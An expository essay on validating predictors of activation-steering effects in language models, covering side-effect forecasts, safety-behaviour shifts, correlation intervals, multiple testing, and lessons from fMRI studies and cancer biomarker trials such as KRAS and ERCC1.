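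Ong and colleagues replaced similarity with a forecast of what later layers do to the vector. From ordinary, unsteered text they learned a matrix W that predicts the activation four or five layers later, and a linear probe r for each behaviour at that later layer. The forecast for the effect of vector v on that behaviour is

predicted side effect = (Wv)·r

For steering vectors not used in the fitting, the forecasts correlated with the measured side effects at ρ = 0.35 to 0.39 on average, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. For the tenth of effects forecast to be largest, the predicted sign was right in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. Because roughly a quarter to a third of these signs were wrong, the method can help researchers choose which behaviours to test first but can't replace the tests.

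The size of a side effect depended mostly on which behaviour was affected. Ranking behaviours by how much other vectors had changed them identified the largest effects better than the new method did. Anyone who has already tested several vectors on a model therefore has a useful list of fragile behaviours to check when testing the next one.

Duan asked a narrower question in June 2026, whether statistics of an SAE feature can show in advance how cleanly it will steer. One target was stability, which is high when steering changes the model's output scores in a similar way on every text:

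stability = average |cosine| between the change on each text and the average change

The other outcome was collateral spread, the number of other features at a later layer that moved by more than a small threshold, divided by the size of the effect on the output. Duan fitted formulas to forecast the outcomes from the features' geometry, how often they occur together and how strongly they push the output scores. For features left out of the fitting, the forecasts correlated with a signed version of stability, which also penalises reversals, at ρ = 0.40 to 0.59 across four models. They correlated with the raw count of disturbed features at ρ = 0.38 to 0.63.

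In the test on new texts, the predictor's benefits varied by model. In GPT-2-small, features that Duan predicted to be clean were more stable than those predicted to be messy (0.610 against 0.538) and had less collateral spread, meaning they disturbed fewer other features per unit of effect (3.49 against 4.01). In Pythia-70M, they were more stable (0.879 against 0.803) but disturbed about as many other features. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, only collateral spread improved, and in Gemma it improved very slightly.

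The best single statistic also varied from model to model. It was crowding among features in GPT-2-small and the length of the feature's detector vector in Gemma. For collateral spread in Pythia and Llama, it was the size of the push on the output scores. When Duan gave Llama an SAE with four times as many features, the benefit on new texts became less consistent and appeared for stability instead of collateral spread. An engineer would therefore need to refit and retest the method for each model and each SAE. The collateral measure is also a stand-in for harm, because disturbing a feature does not necessarily disturb the model's behaviour.

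### Safety behaviours can move while benchmarks stay flat

Siu and colleagues measured the side effects of five steering methods on 18 datasets in nine groups, including refusal, bias, sycophancy, moral judgement and reasoning. They steered three models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias. Average shifts in reasoning were below 2 per cent. Social behaviours such as sycophancy, and moral and political judgements, shifted by about 5 per cent on two models and more than 10 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

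Their summary figure is the root mean square of the changes on all datasets outside the target, which can understate a large loss confined to a few datasets. If the score on one of nine datasets falls by 30 points and the others stay the same, the figure is 10. It also treats improvements and losses alike, so a safety team would need the result for each dataset.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found an even larger gap between ability and safety. They studied a method that adds a vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so that the weights need not learn the trait, and then removes the vector. Across the strengths tested in any one series, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points and coherence did not fall. But with a hallucination vector at the highest strength, the share of harmful HarmBench requests that the model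 fulfilled fell from 61 to 22 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72 to 4 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

Here the side effect was welcome, though much of it may only have restored refusal that fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened. With a sycophancy vector, two safety tests gave different results. In Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench score began and ended at 48 per cent, while compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest rose from 42 to 59 per cent. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences could be noise, but a 17-point rise on one test and no overall change on the other is a good reason to use more than one safety test.

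### An outcome for safety use

If a company wants to add a refusal vector to a chat model as a safeguard, the outcome should come from the model's full answers to the kinds of request that users make. The vector should be tested at the strength the company will use, since its effects can change with strength. The test should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests alone. Siu and colleagues did not test steering towards refusal because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything.

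The average refusal rate should appear next to the number of harmful requests that the original model refused and the steered model answered. These reversals matter most here, and a large gain on other requests does not cancel them. The test set must be big enough to find them. If 100 requests produce no reversals, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent.

Collateral damage should be measured separately from the main effect, with a limit for each ability and each safety behaviour. Raj's pass-or-fail rule is a good model, provided it covers behaviours such as sycophancy as well as the usual benchmarks. A predictor could then forecast whether an intervention will pass, which is a harder and more useful target than the slope of a logit difference.

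Someone also has to check the grader on steered text, because steering produces odd answers that are rare in ordinary text. A garbled reply to a request for weapons instructions, for example, is neither a refusal nor useful help, but a grader may count it as either. Agreement between two language models is not enough. Ong and colleagues' main grader agreed closely with a second one (ρ = 0.93), but one author also rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the grader's scores. The correlation between the author's ratings and those scores reached the paper's threshold of 0.70 for only four behaviours, and the lowest was 0.30. This check was rough, because it used only 20 answers per behaviour and the human ratings began as drafts by a language model. It did identify four behaviours for which the grader could rank answers well, including empathy and the detection of harmful intent. For the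 other eleven, a predictor's correlation with the grades may partly reflect the grader's biases.

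## What a correlation from few cases can show

A test of a predictor can mislead if it covers few cases, even when the outcome is well chosen. Billa's evidence that lens accuracy ranks concepts comes from at most 24 concept families. Another 24 families of the same kind would give a different correlation, and with so few families the difference could be large.

### The width of the interval

A method for 95 per cent confidence intervals produces ranges that contain the true correlation in 95 per cent of samples. Correlations need a special method because they cannot go above 1. If the true correlation is 0.9, a sample can come out far too low but only slightly too high. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher dealt with this by converting r to a scale without limits:

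z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On this scale the errors are roughly symmetrical, and for Pearson's r their standard deviation (the standard error) is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of cases. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the ends of the interval on this scale, and r = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1) converts them back to correlations.

Spearman's rho varies more from sample to sample than this formula allows, especially when the correlation is strong. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed a larger standard error:

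standard error = √((1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3))

For Billa's ρ = 0.86 with 24 families, z is 1.293 and the standard error is √(1.370/21) = 0.255. The interval runs from 0.793 to 1.794 on the z scale, or from 0.66 to 0.95 as a correlation. For ρ = 0.84 with 14 families, z is 1.221 and the standard error is √(1.353/11) = 0.351, so the correlation could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.96, a range that includes both mediocre and nearly perfect predictors.

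The same calculation gives even wider intervals for the two weaker results that Billa obtained after removing the families near the floor:

| Model | ρ | Families | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, all families | 0.86 | 24 | 0.66 to 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, above the floor | 0.84 | 14 | 0.49 to 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B, above the floor | 0.52 | 12 | −0.12 to 0.85 |
| Pythia-2.8B, above the floor | 0.50 | 9 | −0.29 to 0.88 |

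The last three intervals overlap widely, so the effect of model size remains unclear.

Even these intervals may be too narrow. Bonett and Wright checked their formula only on samples of 20 or more. They also assumed that the data follow a two-dimensional bell-shaped distribution, or would after stretching the scales. Data with a third of the families clustered near zero do not meet that assumption. The interval also accounts only for random sampling error, whereas researchers choose their concepts by hand and may favour ones that suit the method.

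In *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013) simulated 100,000 samples from a population with a known correlation. They added cases one at a time and noted when the estimate came within 0.10 of the true value and stayed there. For a true correlation of 0.2, 80 per cent of the samples had settled by 238 cases. For 0.7, the strongest correlation they tried, 80 per cent had settled by 65 cases. In real data, they had seen the correlation between two personality scales fall from 0.69 after 20 participants to 0.26 after 274.

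They had meant to define the band on Fisher's z scale, but a misplaced parenthesis left it on the ordinary correlation scale. The corrected results in the study's code repository, nicebread's *corEvol*, show that it takes about 260 cases whatever the true correlation. The results differ because a band of ±0.10 on the z scale is narrower in ordinary units when the correlation is strong.

### Trying many predictors

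Suppose a researcher has steering results for four models and a predictor that is useless. The predictor could rank four models in 24 equally likely orders, so it has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the true order and scoring ρ = 1. If the researcher tries 20 independent useless predictors, the chance that at least one of them gets a perfect score is

1 − (23/24)²⁰ = 0.57

If a perfectly reversed ranking would also count as a discovery, the chance rises to 82 per cent.

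Researchers can easily reach 20 predictors without noticing, since the four separation measures, each computed at five layers, already make 20. These would overlap, which lowers the chance of a lucky result, but different strengths, prompt formats and outcome definitions would quickly add more.

With more cases, a useless predictor is less likely to correlate well by luck. The best of 20 useless predictors typically has a rank correlation of about 0.4 across 24 cases and about 0.6 across nine. Choosing the best of 20 therefore could not explain a correlation of 0.86 across 24 families, but it could easily produce 0.50 across nine. To judge such a result, readers need to know how many predictors the researchers tried, including any they did not report. A headline result can involve selection even when the paper reports everything, as in Khan and colleagues' paper.

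### Inflated correlations in brain imaging

Brain researchers met this problem on a far larger scale. A functional MRI scan measures a sign of activity in 40,000 or more small cubes of the brain, called voxels. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) looked at 55 papers that correlated this activity with traits such as anxiety, often at 0.8 or above. They asked the researchers how the correlations were calculated and got answers for 53 papers. In 28 of those, the researchers had calculated a correlation for every voxel, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data.

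Vul and colleagues showed that this procedure finds strong correlations in pure noise. They simulated experiments with 10 people, 10,000 voxels and one trait, all random. With 10 people, a voxel needs a correlation above about 0.7 to pass their threshold of p < 0.01, so every voxel that passes appears strongly correlated with the trait. Averaging the selected voxels raises the correlation further, because they all match the trait by chance and the rest of their noise cancels out. The group also correlated the temperature on an Alaskan island with the prices of 3,315 stocks over 10 days. The stocks that passed a high threshold had an average correlation of −0.87.

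The equivalent in steering would be to compute a predictor at every layer, keep the layer where it best matches the outcome, and report that match as the predictor's accuracy. Vul and colleagues recommend choosing the voxels with one half of the data and measuring the correlation with the other half, and the same remedy applies to choosing a layer.

Their paper drew several replies. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) defended whole-brain analysis as a valid one-step way to find regions that correlate reliably with a trait. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, thought the argument was overstated and its main points, including the need to allow for multiple tests, were already familiar. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were badly inflated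 but attributed this mostly to small samples combined with strict thresholds. These positions can be reconciled, because a properly corrected test can detect a real correlation even when the published figure greatly exaggerates its size.

In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (2022), Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues used three datasets with about 50,000 people in total to measure how much small samples exaggerate correlations. Among correlations between a single brain feature and a trait, the largest that held up in a second sample was 0.16. In samples of 25 people, about the usual size in the field, the 99 per cent confidence interval around a correlation was ±0.52.

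Small studies often reported correlations much larger than 0.16 because journals prefer significant results, and in a small study only a large correlation is significant. With 25 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If the true value is 0.16, every significant positive result is at least two and a half times the true value. Stricter thresholds make the exaggeration worse because an estimate has to be even larger to pass them.

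Marek and colleagues also trained models that combined many brain features. Their average correlation with the trait was 0.46 in the training data and 0.17 in new data. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, objected that the 0.46 was inflated because each model was tested on the same people it was trained on. Tested this way, such a model reached about 0.5 even when they shuffled the outcomes. When they used cross-validation, which trains the model on part of the sample and tests it on the rest, the estimates were no longer inflated on average. With a better algorithm, samples of 75 to 500 people were enough for the results to replicate for five of the six traits they tried. But even cross-validated estimates vary widely in small samples, so publishing only the high ones would still inflate the published correlations.

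Another reply concerned which people to study. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, found that taking participants mostly from the two ends of the age range, instead of the middle, strengthened the standardised effect of age on grey-matter volume by 60 per cent. With this design, fewer than 100 people gave results as replicable as about 200 did with the other. The standardised effect was stronger because the ages were more spread out, although age had the same effect on the brain in both designs. The floor effect in steering studies is similar because concepts that barely steer widen the range.

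Steering studies probably don't need thousands of cases. Spisak and colleagues point out that the sample size needed depends mainly on how large the true effect is. Marek and colleagues note that interventions often have larger effects than natural differences between people. If a predictor's true correlation is near 0.8, a few dozen independent cases can show that it is useful.

### Layers and related models as cases

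Many published correlations have plenty of points but few independent cases. Billa's test of layer choice pooled 26 layers from each of five concept families, for a total of 130 points. But neighbouring layers of a model have similar activations, so the results at layer 23 add little to those at layer 22.

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much information such points carry:

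effective number of cases = number of points / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

Here m is the number of points in each group, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the correlation between two points from the same group. If we assume an ICC of 0.5, the 130 points carry as much information as 130/13.5, or about ten, independent cases. They would be equivalent to about 37 independent cases with an ICC of 0.1, and to only five with an ICC of 1.

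The interval depends heavily on how many of the points are independent. After controlling for depth, Billa reports a correlation of 0.507 with a p-value below one in a billion. With 130 independent points, the 95 per cent interval would be 0.37 to 0.63. With ten, it would be −0.24 to 0.88. Ten is a rough figure, because the formula is for averages, and the reduction in effective sample size for a correlation depends on how strongly both quantities cluster. Even so, the reported p-value is far too small. Treating each family as one case gives a more believable figure. All five families had a positive correlation after the control for depth, which would happen once in 32 times if each sign were a coin toss.

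Billa also ran a permutation test, shuffling the steering effects among the layers of each family 10,000 times. No shuffle gave a correlation as high as the real one. But shuffling makes a smooth curve jagged, and two smooth curves that both rise towards the end will nearly always correlate more strongly than a smooth curve and a jagged one. Billa acknowledges that the test ignores the similarity between neighbouring layers, and relies on the control for depth to account for it.

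The five Pythia models that Billa tested are also not independent cases, because they differ in size but share their training data and basic design. Even unrelated models may add less evidence than they seem to when they are tested on the same concepts. Lens accuracy in Gemma-2-2B predicted steering effects in Llama-3.1-8B at ρ = 0.88, almost as well as Llama's own lens accuracy did (0.91). Many of the same concepts are evidently easy for both models, so repeating the test on a second model with the same concepts is only a partial replication.

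Pairs cause a similar problem. In *Similar neural responses predict friendship*, 42 people formed 861 pairs, so each person belonged to 41 of them. The researchers adjusted their standard errors for this overlap, since ignoring it would have made chance findings look significant. Studies of side effects need the same adjustment, because one unusual steering vector appears in dozens of pairs.

### Pooling groups and controlling for depth

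Pooling can also change the correlation itself. In this invented example, a researcher tests three concepts on each of two models:

| Model | Concept | Predictor | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A | 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Within each model, concepts with higher predictor values steer worse, and r is −1. Across all six rows, r is +0.81 because model B scores higher than model A on both measures. An engineer could correctly infer from the pooled figure that model B is easier to steer. But an engineer who had already chosen a model and picked the concept with the highest predictor value would get the one that steers worst.

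In the same way, pooling can create a correlation where none exists. The solution is to analyse differences within groups separately from differences between them, as Bhattarai and Alhanai did. Kang and colleagues give similar advice for brain scans repeated over several years, where common models assume that ageing within one person has the same effect as an age difference between two people.

Depth needs care because many quantities change with it. The usual control, a partial correlation, fits a straight line between each quantity and the layer number, then correlates what is left over. This fully removes the effect of depth only if that effect is linear. Suppose a model has six layers. For every concept, the predictor takes the values 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 from first layer to last, and the steering effect takes the values 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. The predictor is useless for choosing a layer for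 a particular concept because every concept has the same pattern. But the correlation across layers is 0.93, and it is still 0.76 after controlling for layer number, because both curves are flat and then rise, and subtracting a straight line from each doesn't remove that shared bend.

Billa's lens accuracy has roughly this shape, so the partial correlation of 0.507 doesn't rule out that lens accuracy and steering both improve only in late layers. A better test would subtract each layer's average across concepts from both measures, then check whether a concept with unusually high lens accuracy at some layer also steers unusually well there. This test would need many more than five concepts.

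### Noise in both measurements

So far the problems have mostly made predictors look too good. Measurement noise usually does the opposite. If a researcher grades only a few answers for each concept, the steering scores will be partly random, and even a perfect predictor cannot forecast the random part. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how much this weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the predictor × reliability of the outcome)

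Reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same thing. If the true correlation is 0.8, the predictor's reliability is 0.9, and the outcome's is 0.4, the observed correlation will average 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.48.

This formula first made Vul and colleagues suspicious of the published correlations. They estimated reliabilities of at most about 0.8 for personality tests and 0.7 for brain scans, so even a perfect relationship should on average produce a correlation of only about 0.75, but many of the published ones were higher.

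The formula also helps to interpret null results. The confidence interval for Bas and Novak's near-zero correlation had an upper limit of about 0.24. If the reliabilities were 0.9 and 0.4, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.24 and be compatible with their data, but a true correlation of 0.76 would appear as 0.46, which is outside the interval.

Reliability is easy to measure in steering. A researcher can split the test prompts into two halves, score every vector on each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. A correlation of r between the halves implies a reliability of 2r/(1 + r) for the full set, so a correlation of 0.5 implies a reliability of 0.67. If that is too low, the best response is to grade more answers. Similarly, in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025) recommend scanning each person for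 longer.

Spearman's formula corrects for measurement noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities, but this also magnifies sampling error. According to *At what sample size do latent variable correlations stabilize?* (2019), correlations free of measurement error need about 490 cases to stabilize in typical research. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. If the predictor and the outcome both come from the same small set of prompts, an odd prompt can push both up, and the observed correlation may be too high.

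### Good averages that hide failures

Generalisation measures in machine learning are a similar case. Researchers calculate them from a trained network to predict how much worse it will do on new data than on its training data. An earlier study compared many of these measures by their average performance over a large set of networks, and some did well.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures derived from that study on networks trained to classify images. It grouped the comparisons into environments, each with its own training conditions, and calculated how often each measure ranked networks in the wrong order in each environment (its sign-error). A measure counted as robust only if its sign-error was low in every environment. No measure met this standard in 1.6 million ranking evaluations. Some had low errors in most environments but failed badly in others,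 and averaging had hidden these failures. On one of the two image datasets, a few measures were reliable in about 90 per cent of environments.

A measure that is right in 90 per cent of environments could still be valuable if engineers knew which environments to avoid. For steering predictors, that would mean reporting a separate result for each model, type of concept and prompt format, with the worst result next to the average. Khan and colleagues' crowding measure, for example, predicted in the right direction on Gemma and Llama but in the wrong direction on Qwen3-8B, so an average over the three models would not describe any of them.

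### Resampling, holding out and registering

When points from the same family are related, the interval should treat each family as one case. With five concept families, the researcher draws five at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all 26 layers of each family drawn. The researcher then recalculates the correlation, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the results. Five families allow only 126 different combinations, so the interval will be crude. With so few families, listing the correlation for each one is just as informative.

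The same principle applies to splitting data for a test. If layer 22 of a family helps to set a threshold and layer 23 of that family is in the test, the test is too easy. All the layers of a concept should be on the same side of the split, and so should all the versions of a model. Marek and colleagues likewise kept siblings in the same half of their data. Any choice between predictors should also be made without the test data, since using it would repeat the problem that Vul and colleagues found.

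Holding out families does not help if a researcher keeps adjusting the predictor until it passes. Spisak and colleagues therefore recommend registering the analysis in advance and testing one final model once on the held-out sample. For a steering predictor, the registration should fix the formula, the layer, the steering strength, the outcome, the direction of the expected relationship and the rule for excluding cases. Registration makes even a small test more convincing. A single predictor named beforehand has a 1 in 120 chance of ranking five new models perfectly by luck, but the chance rises to 15 per cent if the researcher tries 20 independent predictors and picks the best.

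New cases also cost much less in this field than in brain imaging, where Marek and colleagues put the price of scanning at about $1,000 an hour. Billa's analysis of the concept families took about two hours per model on a single consumer graphics card. By Bonett and Wright's calculations, 72 independent cases would narrow the confidence interval around a rank correlation of 0.8 to a width of about 0.2. Steering 72 families at Billa's rate would take about six hours per model, though someone would first have to write the extra families.

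## What medicine requires of a test that selects treatment

A correlation from 72 independent concept families could show quite precisely how well a predictor tracks the results of steering, but not whether using it helps engineers make better choices. Doctors ask that second question about a test that selects a treatment.

*Genomic Biomarkers for Personalized Medicine* separates three requirements. Analytical validity means the test measures its target accurately and repeatably. Clinical validity means the result is associated with how patients fare or how much a treatment helps them. Clinical utility means patients do better when doctors use the test. A marker can meet the first two requirements and fail the third. According to *From Biomarker Measurement to Clinical Utility*, an October 2026 review, doctors may measure a marker precisely, find that it is independently associated with the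 outcome and use it to improve a predictive model, all without evidence that measuring it improves care. Most of the published evidence on intervention predictors is about clinical validity.

### Does the measurement repeat?

An intervention predictor has analytical validity if recomputing it with other prompts, another random seed or a different number of examples gives nearly the same value. A researcher can check this by drawing several sets of examples for each behaviour and computing the predictor on every set. If the values vary as much within one behaviour as between behaviours, the predictor's ranking of behaviours is mostly noise.

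Directional agreement has a problem of this kind, because its value depends on the number of pairs. Suppose there are n differences of equal length, and the cosine between any two of them is c. Then

agreement = √((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

If the differences have nothing in common, c is 0 and agreement is 1/√n, because the average includes the difference being compared with it. Agreement is therefore 0.32 both for ten unrelated pairs and for 250 pairs that share a weak but real direction (c = 0.1). Comparing each difference with the average of the others lowers agreement for unrelated pairs to about zero, though using the same number of pairs for every behaviour is still safer.

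Other predictors are sensitive to different things. Khan and colleagues' neighbour density has no sampling error, since it is computed directly from the SAE's weights, but retraining the SAE from another seed would give somewhat different directions. Billa's code looked for the wrong token in Mistral, which was also a failure of analytical validity. Such failures are common in medicine too. *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry*, a position paper from September 2026, says that researchers often run biomarker tests in trials without this kind of validation, then draw conclusions about the marker's clinical meaning that the test can't support.

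### Why a good forecast may not help anyone choose

Suppose an engineer has a score for each of many concepts, with half of the scores high and half low, and can either steer the model or write a better prompt. The invented success rates below describe two situations that differ only in how well prompting works.

| Score | Steering | Prompting, case A | Prompting, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 90% | 50% |
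| Low | 30% | 50% | 50% |

The score predicts steering success equally well in both cases. In case A it is purely prognostic, because high-scoring concepts are easier with either method and prompting is always 20 points better. An engineer who steers the high-scoring concepts and prompts for the rest succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Ignoring the score and prompting for everything would raise that to 70 per cent. In case B, steering is 20 points better for high-scoring concepts and 20 points worse for low-scoring ones. Following the score again gives 60 per cent, but using either method for every concept gives only 50.

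A study that only steers has only the steering column, so it cannot tell these cases apart. The number that does is the treatment-by-marker interaction:

interaction = (steering − prompting, high score) − (steering − prompting, low score)

It is −20 − (−20) = 0 points in case A and 20 − (−20) = 40 points in case B.

An interaction is necessary but not sufficient for choosing between methods. If prompting succeeded on 95 per cent of high-scoring concepts and 75 per cent of low-scoring ones, the interaction would be 20 points and prompting would still be better for both. The better method has to change with the score, or at least its advantage has to become too small to justify the extra resources it needs. Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. In case A, the odds of success with steering are 0.26 times the odds with prompting for high scores and 0.43 times for low scores,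 so an analysis of odds would find an interaction even though the engineer should prompt in both rows.

Doctors need a large randomised trial to show that a marker can select treatment. With half the patients in each marker group, estimating the interaction between marker and treatment takes four times as many patients as estimating the average treatment effect with the same precision. Engineers can instead run both methods on every concept and check whether the score correlates with the difference in results. If fine-tuning is also an option, they need its results too, and the score is useful only if it helps to identify the best of the three.

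The published correlations mostly don't meet this requirement. Billa measures the change from the unsteered model, which compares steering with doing nothing, but not with prompting or fine-tuning. Lens accuracy is high partly because the model knows the answers, so a good prompt may well work on the same concepts. Prompting did far better than steering on average in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, so a useful score would have to identify the concepts on which steering closes that gap.

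### KRAS and cetuximab

Cetuximab, a drug for colorectal cancer, blocks EGFR, a receptor that signals tumour cells to grow. The K-ras protein passes on this signal. Some mutations in its gene, KRAS, keep the protein active even when the receptor is blocked, so cetuximab should not work against tumours with those mutations.

*K-ras Mutations and Benefit from Cetuximab in Advanced Colorectal Cancer* (Karapetis, Khambata-Ford and colleagues, 2008) tested this with stored tumour samples from 394 of the 572 patients in a randomised trial. The trial compared cetuximab plus supportive care with supportive care alone.

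| KRAS | Median survival with cetuximab | Median survival without | Alive after a year with cetuximab | Alive after a year without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmutated | 9.5 months | 4.8 months | 28.3% | 20.1% |
| Mutated | 4.5 months | 4.6 months | 13.2% | 19.6% |

Among patients given cetuximab, those with unmutated KRAS lived about twice as long as the others. Among patients not given cetuximab, survival was about the same with and without the mutation, so a slower disease in the unmutated group doesn't explain the difference. The interaction, which is the difference in cetuximab's effect between the two KRAS groups, was (28.3 − 20.1) − (13.2 − 19.6) = 14.6 percentage points for one-year survival. The formal test used hazard ratios, here the death rate with cetuximab divided by the rate without it. The ratio was 0.55 in patients with unmutated KRAS and 0.98 in the others, and the interaction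 was significant (p = 0.01).

The analysis was retrospective, but Karapetis and colleagues took two precautions that steering researchers could easily copy. The statisticians wrote their analysis plan before anyone tested the samples for mutations, and the laboratory staff did not know the patients' outcomes.

A randomised trial of panitumumab, another antibody against EGFR, found the same pattern, as reported in *KRAS mutation testing in the treatment of metastatic colorectal cancer*. Among treated patients, tumours shrank in 21 of 124 with unmutated KRAS and in none of 84 with a mutation.

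KRAS testing is mainly useful for ruling patients out. Even among patients with unmutated KRAS, only 12.8 per cent of those on cetuximab had a measurable tumour response. Lens accuracy has a floor effect, so it may also be useful mainly for ruling interventions out.

### Hiding the intervention from the forecaster

Someone can forecast the results of a treatment fairly accurately while making little use of what the treatment is. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, measured how far this happens with models that forecast clinical trials. Koyun took 9,996 comparisons from 7,207 registered trials, each giving the outcome with a treatment minus the outcome in a comparison group. Every forecasting model had a blind version. It received the same information about the disease, the patients, the outcome and the type of comparison, but not the name or description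 of the treatment. Koyun then calculated

interventional skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the full version / mean squared error of the blind version)

For yes-or-no outcomes, a model trained on the trial registry had 21 per cent less squared error than always guessing the average, but its blind version had 30 per cent less. Its interventional skill was therefore −0.12, so the 21 per cent reduction is not evidence that it can predict treatment effects. Koyun attributes most of the negative value to how the model combined the treatment text with other text. Other versions of the model had skill close to zero.

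Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, did better when it read the trial protocols. It removed 57 per cent of the error when the treatment was shown and 46 per cent when it was hidden, which gives an interventional skill of 0.20 (95 per cent interval 0.08 to 0.31). The model did use the treatment, because swapping the two groups in the prompt reversed the sign of 86 per cent of its non-trivial forecasts. But it achieved about four-fifths of its improvement over the average even when the drug was hidden.

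The 0.20 is probably too low as a measure of the treatment's contribution, because the blind text still contained clues. A smaller model could guess the hidden drug's class 45 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent by chance. But Sonnet may also have seen some of the trial results during training, which could make the 0.20 too high. Koyun could test for this only with an older open model. Its skill on trials completed after its training was 0.01, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12, which is too wide to settle the question.

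The same control would work for steering. A researcher could collect results for many concepts under steering, prompting and fine-tuning, then train one forecaster on the full data and another on the data with all information about the method removed. Removing that information would take care. For instance, a steering strength left in the data could reveal the kind of vector used, because probe-based vectors can need much higher strengths than difference-of-means vectors.

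A concept's lens accuracy is the same whichever method the engineer plans to use. That isn't a fault in itself, since a patient's KRAS status is also the same whichever drug the doctor prescribes. Lens accuracy should be judged by whether forecasts that combine it with the method are better than forecasts that use it alone.

### ERCC1 and an unreliable antibody

Like KRAS, the DNA-repair protein ERCC1 had a plausible mechanism and a significant interaction in a randomised trial. Cisplatin kills cancer cells by damaging their DNA, so it should work better on tumours that lack ERCC1. *DNA repair by ERCC1 in non-small-cell lung cancer* (2006) tested this on 761 lung tumours from patients randomly assigned to chemotherapy or observation after surgery. Chemotherapy reduced the death rate in patients whose tumours lacked ERCC1 (hazard ratio 0.65) but not in the others (1.14). The interaction had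 a p-value of 0.009, about the same as for KRAS.

The Hospitalist's *ERCC1 fails to predict chemo response in NSCLC* reports that Jean-Charles Soria and colleagues could not confirm the 2006 finding in 494 samples from two other trials. The hazard ratio was 1.16 without ERCC1 and 0.78 with it. If anything, this was the opposite of the original pattern, though the interaction was not significant (p = 0.23). The researchers then restained tissue from the original trial with the same antibody, 8F1, and found ERCC1 in tumours that the 2006 study had classified as lacking it.

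They suspected that the 8F1 antibody had changed between 2006 and 2011 but could not test this. They tried 15 other antibodies, and none could pick out the one form of ERCC1 that fully repairs DNA. *Measuring ERCC1 protein expression in cancer specimens* reports that other researchers had found that 8F1 also binds an unrelated protein, yet it was still the most widely used ERCC1 antibody. It remains unclear whether ERCC1 predicts the benefit of cisplatin, because nobody had measured it reliably.

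By then other researchers had designed a trial around the marker. In one group of the French TASTE trial, lung cancer patients with an EGFR mutation were candidates for a different drug, and the rest had chemotherapy after surgery only if their tumours lacked ERCC1. The ASCO Post's *Phase II Trial Shows Feasibility of Customized Adjuvant Treatment in NSCLC* reports that 25 per cent of the trial's patients tested positive for ERCC1, compared with 44 per cent in the 2006 study. The investigators cancelled the larger trial that was due to follow.

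A new tokenizer, chat template or software version can change a steering predictor in the same way, by altering the activations that go into its formula, even if the formula stays the same. A simple safeguard is to record the predictor's values on a reference set of prompts and recompute them before each new use. Soria and colleagues found their discrepancy only because the old tissue still existed. The equivalent for steering is to keep the exact weights, prompts and code, which is difficult if the model is available only through a company's servers.

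### Three trial designs

Medical researchers have three main designs for testing a marker, and each has an equivalent in steering.

| Design | Equivalent for a steering predictor | What researchers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Marker-stratified | Steer and prompt on every concept, whatever its score | Whether the better method changes with the score |
| Enrichment | Steer and prompt only on high-scoring concepts | Whether steering beats prompting when the score is high |
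| Marker-guided strategy | Let the score choose the method for half the concepts, and use one fixed method for the rest | Whether following the score gives better results overall |

In a marker-stratified trial, researchers measure the marker in everyone and randomise patients within each marker group, which fills all four cells of the two-by-two table of marker status and treatment. *Randomized Prospective Biomarker Trial of ERCC1 for Comparing Platinum and Nonplatinum Therapy* (Lee, Falzon and colleagues, 2017) used this design for 648 patients with advanced lung cancer. The researchers expected patients with ERCC1 to do better on paclitaxel than on cisplatin. In the larger of two tumour groups, the hazard ratio for paclitaxel was 1.11 with ERCC1 and 0.99 without it, with no sign of an interaction between ERCC1 and treatment (p = 0.64). The trial used antibody 8F1, so that antibody's problems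 apply to these results too.

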